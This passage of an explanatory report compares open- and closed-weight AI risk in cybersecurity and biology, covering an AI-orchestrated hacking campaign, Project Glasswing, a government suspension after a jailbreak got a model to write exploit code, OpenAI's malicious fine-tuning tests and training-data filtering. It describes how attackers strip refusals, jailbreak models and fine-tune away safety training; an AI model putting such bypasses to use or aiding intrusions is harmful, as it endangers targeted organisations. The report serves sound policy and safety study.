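After Anthropic published its account, US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also quotes LeCun accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence". David Sacks had made a similar accusation, according to The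 Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

Anthropic's account doesn't support this charge very well. It never mentions open-weight models, and it recommends better safeguards and more sharing of threat information. It also describes a serious failure of a closed model, which is unlikely to persuade people that closed models are safe. Amodei later denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

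LeCun still had reason to worry about how lawmakers might use the story. If Congress required every developer to watch for misuse of its models and cut off offenders, Anthropic could comply, but a company that publishes weights could not. Such a law could keep capable open models off the market without mentioning them. This would benefit Anthropic commercially, just as lighter rules would have benefited Meta. That benefit doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the attack or published its account to bring about such a law.

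### The missing technical evidence

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and digital fingerprints of their files. Companies that investigate an intrusion usually publish these so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic didn't name the hacking tools that Claude had used either, although it said that most were freely available.

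Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". If so, organisations could defend themselves with tools they already had, though they might face many more attacks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that defenders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had speeded up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable Claude's work had been.

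Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had chosen not to release them to the general public. This helped the organisations that received them, but a hospital without such an agreement had no indicators to search for, and independent researchers couldn't check the account. A month earlier the security company Volexity had published indicators for a different group, which it also linked to China and believed was using language models, so publication was at least possible.

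The public also has to take much of the link to the Chinese state on trust. Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he couldn't reveal all the other evidence that pointed to China.

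Anthropic has since partly answered Easterly's question about what the AI contributed. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues compared the campaign with a standard catalogue of hacking methods. The group had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as only medium risk. The group stood out because it had Claude link the steps of an attack and decide what to do next. The comparison did not include logs that outsiders could check.

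In its September 2026 account, Anthropic published internet addresses and domains used by several other groups. Publishing them didn't require releasing any weights, so keeping Claude closed doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld the same kind of evidence in 2025.

### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

The closest counterpart to the Claude campaign that used downloaded models became public in November 2026. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data.

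The operator first tried commercial models, which helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit security flaws. Chinese open-weight models offered as commercial services refused too. The operator then turned to abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, and ran them locally. These were less effective. They made many mistakes and produced more material than one person could handle.

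Acronis' findings support advocates of restriction on one important point, because the operator used altered weights to get around a refusal, and no developer could then cut off access. The findings also suggest that the refusals helped, since they forced the operator to use worse tools, which made the attacks less effective.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign in 2026 that is harder to classify because the operator mainly used an open-weight model, DeepSeek, through its developer's own online service. The operator was in Zhuhai, China. DeepSeek could have kept records and closed the account, as Anthropic did, but Unit 42 doesn't report that the company did either. Unit 42 does report that OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests from an account believed to belong to the same operator, and that OpenAI disabled the account before Unit 42 contacted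 the company.

The operator tried to attack more than 460 targets by hand or with AI. The AI made it much faster to look for targets, but the attacks that DeepSeek ran on its own all failed. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and took over 11 computer notebooks.

Other evidence shows how many people could misuse downloaded models, but not how many do. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys of open models that people had left reachable over the internet. The researchers found hundreds of models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. They could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harm. That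 is about 2 percent of all the models they observed, but they could not see the instructions given to the other three quarters. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne compared the situation to an iceberg.

According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Russian-speaking hackers were discussing in June 2026 how to use GLM-5.2, the model that later helped Hugging Face. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, said an attacker could run it with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware that researchers had seen wasn't very good.

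These investigations don't show closed models to be safe either. Cisco's Talos research group collected records of attackers' conversations with hosted AI tools. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that safeguards gave little protection and that most attackers got what they wanted without any sophisticated technique. This is hard to reconcile with the persistent refusals Acronis saw. The two groups studied different attackers making different requests, so neither result shows how often safeguards work in general.

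### Why counting known cases doesn't settle it

Threat reports contain many more detailed cases of misuse of hosted models than of downloaded ones. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned in one year, including only those with enough detail for the study. Misuse of a downloaded model usually leaves its developer with no records to count, so the difference does not show that attackers mostly prefer closed models.

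Suppose 1,000 criminals use a hosted model, and its developer catches and reports 200 of them. Another 5,000 use a downloaded model, and investigators happen to find 50. The public record then contains four times as many cases involving the hosted model, although five times as many criminals used the downloaded one. Nobody can work out the real numbers from the record without knowing what share of each group gets caught, and nobody knows either share.

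Downloaded models can still leave traces on an attacker's own computer, but investigators have to obtain those traces. Unit 42 was lucky that the Zhuhai operator's AI agent accidentally put its whole working folder on the internet. A more careful operator, or one whose agent didn't expose its files, might never have appeared in a report. Talos' collection is skewed towards hosted models for a different reason. Talos looked for the logs that tools such as Claude Code leave on users' machines.

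Investigators who start from the attack may not be able to tell which model the attackers used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the program, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the attackers had used its own model, Gemini, but couldn't say which model they had used. Such a case counts as an AI-assisted attack, but it can't be used to compare the risks of open and closed weights because the model is unidentified.

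Criminals' conversations are also becoming less reliable evidence of how they use AI. Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, found that in the first half of 2026 attackers were increasingly running AI tools on their own machines, so they had less need to look for such services on public underground networks, where Flashpoint could see them.

Attackers who use hosted models may also differ from those who don't. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude when they could run a private model with less risk of discovery. "So they did want to be seen," she told CyberScoop. They may instead have thought Claude was the best tool available. A group that cared more about secrecy would have good reason to avoid Claude, and Anthropic would have no record of that group's attacks.

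Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 account "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A developer that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem to have a bigger problem than one that does neither.

The individual cases better show what attackers do after a refusal. The operator in Taiwan moved to local models and got worse results. Talos saw another attacker switch from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task. A refusal hinders this kind of attacker only while models without safeguards are worse at the job, and for ordinary hacking they may no longer be. An article in Lawfare describes a low-skilled hacker who used the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with little resistance, and argues that Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model run locally, could now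 automate the work equally well. If so, monitoring closed models mainly helps against attacks that need a more capable model than anyone can download.

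## Claude Mythos: a powerful model given only to vetted defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that make or run important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Advocates of restriction often argue that vetted access can serve defenders well enough without the release of model weights, and Project Glasswing put that approach into practice.

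### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, describes a model that found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it. The maintainers had patched both by the time Anthropic described them. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it was mostly guessing about future misuse, whereas Anthropic had specific flaws to show the people responsible for the software.

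Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its report on testing, that it was withholding general release because of the large increase in capabilities. In its first progress report, published on 22 May as *Project Glasswing* (2026), it explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Anthropic also expected rivals to catch up soon. In June it estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months, and warned that some of them might release their models without safeguards.

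Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. It planned to sell models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards, and to get the most widely used software repaired in the meantime.

### Who received it and on what terms

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their defences by simulating attacks.

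Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, because volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on. The partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

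On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

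### How capable the model was in tests

The UK AISI tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

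AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version did better, solving the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easier targets than a well-run company's would be. The model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

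### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Outsiders can check few of these figures, because companies don't publish the details of flaws they haven't repaired.

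More is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. It has since been patched, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported have not. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, recorded that Anthropic's dashboard on 22 May listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches, which raised the share patched from 6 to 12 percent. These counts cover all of Anthropic's models, so they overstate what Mythos alone contributed.

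Most of the delay comes from the human work after a flaw is found. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. It had sent them another 3,225 without outside review. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

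A comparison in the May report suggests that access to Mythos was not what limited repairs. Companies using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code with their own staff, while the open-source patches usually depended on volunteers. Shevlane and Dafoe's condition that a remedy must exist and spread easily is only half met, because a patch is usually possible but somebody has to write it and users then have to install it.

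In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to the lack of evidence, writing that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic's answer is the security industry's usual one. It gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and in the meantime it publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint. When the full description appears, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten it, though the hash can't show that the flaw was real or serious.

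*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside audit of the published ledger about five months into the project, found problems with both the severity ratings and the record-keeping. Garrity did the audit for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Eighteen of the flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

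Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90 percent of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, since most of the reported flaws were still waiting for a maintainer and could still prove real. The gap in severity is a better reason for caution, because if it holds for the rest, many of the flaws counted as "high- or critical-severity" in Anthropic's headline figures are less dangerous than that label suggests.

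### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

If anyone could have found these flaws with a cheap open model, withholding Mythos would have protected nobody and denied defenders little. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tested part of this idea in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models he tried found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major result. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens.

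The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b identified the whole problem, but most of the other models missed important parts of it, and one labeled the code robust.

Fort made the task much easier than Mythos's. He picked out the faulty function and told the models how it fitted into the system, whereas Mythos had to search through whole programs. He acknowledges this, but argues that a well-designed search system could narrow down the code and leave the rest to a cheap model. That is plausible, and AISLE has found many real flaws with such a system. However, AISLE also sells the system, and this experiment did not test the search.

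The small models can also report flaws in safe code. One still reported a flaw when somebody gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran the faulty and repaired versions three times each through six models. All six found the flaw every time, but only gpt-oss-120b also recognised the repaired code as safe every time. Three models reported a flaw in the repaired code on every run. A model that flags nearly all code can catch every flaw, but maintainers who are already short of time would have to sort through its false alarms.

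The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes AISLE's work as one of two replication efforts that undermine Anthropic's case for exclusivity, though neither disputes how well the model performs overall. Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but he offers no data.

The research group Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building a working attack on it. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to build working attacks. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

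The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

The code of curl, a program for transferring data, was a hard test for Mythos because other AI tools had already searched it. Mythos flagged five flaws, and curl's maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage in this area is more that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

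This strengthens Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos more than its case for Glasswing. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, and cheaper models can do much of that work. Attackers need working attacks, and Mythos had its clearest lead in producing them. Withholding the model may therefore have hurt defenders outside the programme less than the publicity implied, while denying attackers a capability they could not easily get elsewhere.

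### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks all had Mythos from the start, so a smaller competitor could reasonably complain that Anthropic had given larger rivals an unfair advantage, whether or not it meant to.

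If only a few organisations can have the model, it makes sense to choose the makers of widely used software. A hospital outside Glasswing benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, provided the hospital installs the update. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine the hospital's own booking system or notice an old server it has left connected to the internet.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. It had admitted about 200 by then. At the launch, it suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. Such a body could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals, and its decisions would not depend on who buys Anthropic's products.

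OpenAI makes similar choices through Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hugging Face had not joined when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs in July. The US government can also influence who is trusted. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI first gave a preview to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

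### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the government made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to both.

The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

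Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only that the model identified minor, already known flaws.

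Anthropic argued that the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. It tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If those tests were fair, the marginal risk from this bypass was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that result, however, and officials may have worried about what else the technique would make possible. They have not published their reasoning.

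The company also objected to the standard that one narrow bypass justifies a recall. It thinks no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so this standard would stop nearly every new release. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic began restoring it to a set of US organisations. Wingrove and Metz noted that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day,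 after 19 days of controls and suspension. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to the remaining partners, including those abroad.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The first factor is marginal risk, and Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about it in June.

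### What a defender can lose

The suspension showed that defenders can lose access to a restricted model through no fault of their own, however carefully the company vetted them. The order followed a report of a bypass in Fable 5, but it also cut off access to Mythos 5, a different version that Anthropic had given to vetted defenders because it had fewer safeguards. They lost it on a Friday evening.

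Foreign defenders had the most reason to worry. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was expanding Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. When access returned, American organisations got it first. A European water company that builds its defences around an American model now has to consider whether the US government will let it keep using the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls to determine the nationality of people who use AI.

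The June order probably did limited damage. Mythos 5 had been out for three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and the order did not cover older models. A similar order a year later, in the middle of an attack, might do much more harm.

An open-weight model on a defender's own machines would keep working through such an order, even if a government made it illegal to use, so organisations with trusted access have good reason to keep a capable one in reserve. This doesn't mean Anthropic should have published Mythos's weights. If the Amazon researchers had found a bypass that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, being able to withdraw the model within hours would have been extremely valuable.

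### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic has since given many more defenders access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch flaws, work that had fallen behind in the first months of Glasswing. On 6 October it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), anyone with a paid plan, including individuals, can apply.

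In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, following the pattern it set with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos is for vetted security teams and life scientists. Mythos costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

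For most work, the public loses little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

Vetted users still give up some privacy because Anthropic normally keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. It is introducing a system that will run these checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and some existing customers can avoid retention until that system is ready. Customers still don't have their own copy of the model, so these changes don't remove the risk of another suspension.

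The hacking ability that Anthropic withheld from the public in April is no longer unusual among its products. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent on CyScenarioBench, a test of long simulated attacks, according to Epoch AI. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scores 67.6 percent when tested without its safeguards. The test's tasks may have changed in between, but the difference is large. Most people can now buy access to a kind of model they couldn't use in April. If somebody finds a jailbreak that works across a wide range of hacking tasks, anyone with an account could use that jailbreak until Anthropic notices.

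## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model before its weights are released

When researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off, train a new filter and put the model back on sale. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do any of this afterwards, so it has to find out beforehand how much harm people could do with the model. OpenAI tried to do this in the summer of 2025, before it released gpt-oss.

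OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only models, which the company published on 5 August under a permissive licence. The larger has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were soon downloading the larger model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. They contrast it with an update to the closed model GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that update in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but the company has no way to withdraw gpt-oss.

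### Why ordinary tests are not enough

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated a model's potential harm by counting how often it refused dangerous requests. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), points out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can modify before using it.

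Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about a hundred training examples to remove refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own work may weaken them by accident.

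Refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes how a model responds without removing what it learned earlier. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with little success so far. Casper and colleagues report that when independent teams attack these defences, even the best fail within several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the weights). Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

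Attackers can also use fine-tuning to teach a model skills it lacked. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model does not apply to the versions other people make from it, and that developers should not publish the weights of frontier models. OpenAI responded to the same problem by making the dangerous versions itself and testing them.

### How OpenAI made gpt-oss more dangerous

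Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training included web searches during reasoning, expert questions, and laboratory procedures that contained deliberate mistakes. The cybersecurity training used 264 challenges from hacking competitions and gave the model a command line and a web browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained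 the solutions.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with other open models. It therefore compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

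### What the tests found

The biology training improved the model's performance, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and trailed it on the other three. It was good at answering written questions but weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one test of that skill, every model scored below the median PhD scientist's 42 percent.

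SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open models at biology, but on most tests another open model came close.

The cybersecurity training barely helped. The altered model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and neither model could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code in private, but would risk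 discovery on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area. The company also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They saw a draft of the study and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added a troubleshooting test built from laboratory procedures that had never appeared online. It declined to rerun every test with software that lets a model make several attempts and keep the best, because it expected little gain.

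### What the comparisons measure

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to measure marginal risk, but it didn't have the capacity to give every other model the same extra training. The real lead of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the measured lead.

The comparison with o3 is less useful for this purpose. Someone who wants to misuse o3 has to get past its safeguards while OpenAI can monitor the account, whereas nobody monitors a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. Even if the two models have the same score, gpt-oss may be more dangerous to release. The comparison mainly placed gpt-oss below the High level, though not far below it in biology. OpenAI had just begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

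All these scores are also indirect evidence. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results could have been off by several points. The study didn't measure whether a novice with gpt-oss would get further in a laboratory than one with a search engine.

Even so, the study is far better evidence than a count of refusals, and other developers have been slow to copy it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model, describes a milder test, in which the developers examined versions with the refusals removed and found that these gave no useful information on military and insurgent topics in the cases they tried. Removing refusals shows what information a model already contains, but not what an attacker with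 a large budget could add through further training.

### Why the result expires

OpenAI began testing with DeepSeek R1 as its baseline, since it was the main open competitor at the time. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before the testing ended, and they were already competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology.

Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test and the altered gpt-oss scores 54. Releasing gpt-oss would raise the best score available to attackers by 4 points. If a rival releases an open model that scores 54 first, releasing gpt-oss would add nothing, although it would be as dangerous as before. A company could therefore make its release look harmless by waiting for another developer to release a comparable model. Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases add up.

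The absolute risk of a published model can also rise after its release, as attackers get better training data, fine-tuning methods and software for running agents. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple agent software, and their training data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real programs. In 2026 Stanislav Fort of AISLE used gpt-oss-120b to identify the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. Fort had already picked out the faulty code, so this doesn't put gpt-oss above OpenAI's threshold, but the hacking puzzles of 2025 did not measure this use of the weights.

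OpenAI can repeat its tests on gpt-oss every few months, but if the results get worse, it can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High level. A company whose model reached that level in a test like theirs would have reason to keep the weights private, unless it could remove the dangerous ability in a way that attackers could not easily reverse.

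### Filtering the training data

One way to do this is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AISI, trained several models from scratch. All had the same design, 6.9 billion weights and the same amount of training text, about 550 billion word fragments. For some of them, the team first filtered dangerous biology material out of the text.

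The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms common in papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

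The team measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for chance, so the team first removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. In a harder format that kept models from comparing the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

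The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the best of the added safeguards.

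Whether 10,000 steps is enough depends on the attacker. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is hardly an obstacle, but O'Brien and colleagues think good training data might be. The research materials they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering should therefore do more to stop an amateur than a government weapons programme, which already has the experts and the data.

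### When the information comes from outside

Filtering failed when the team gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, because the models could use it well. An agent with a search engine might find such passages itself.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is true of a single fact, but less reassuring for a long project in which a model has to find, combine and apply many papers. But experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, and a model that knows no virology may also search poorly. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

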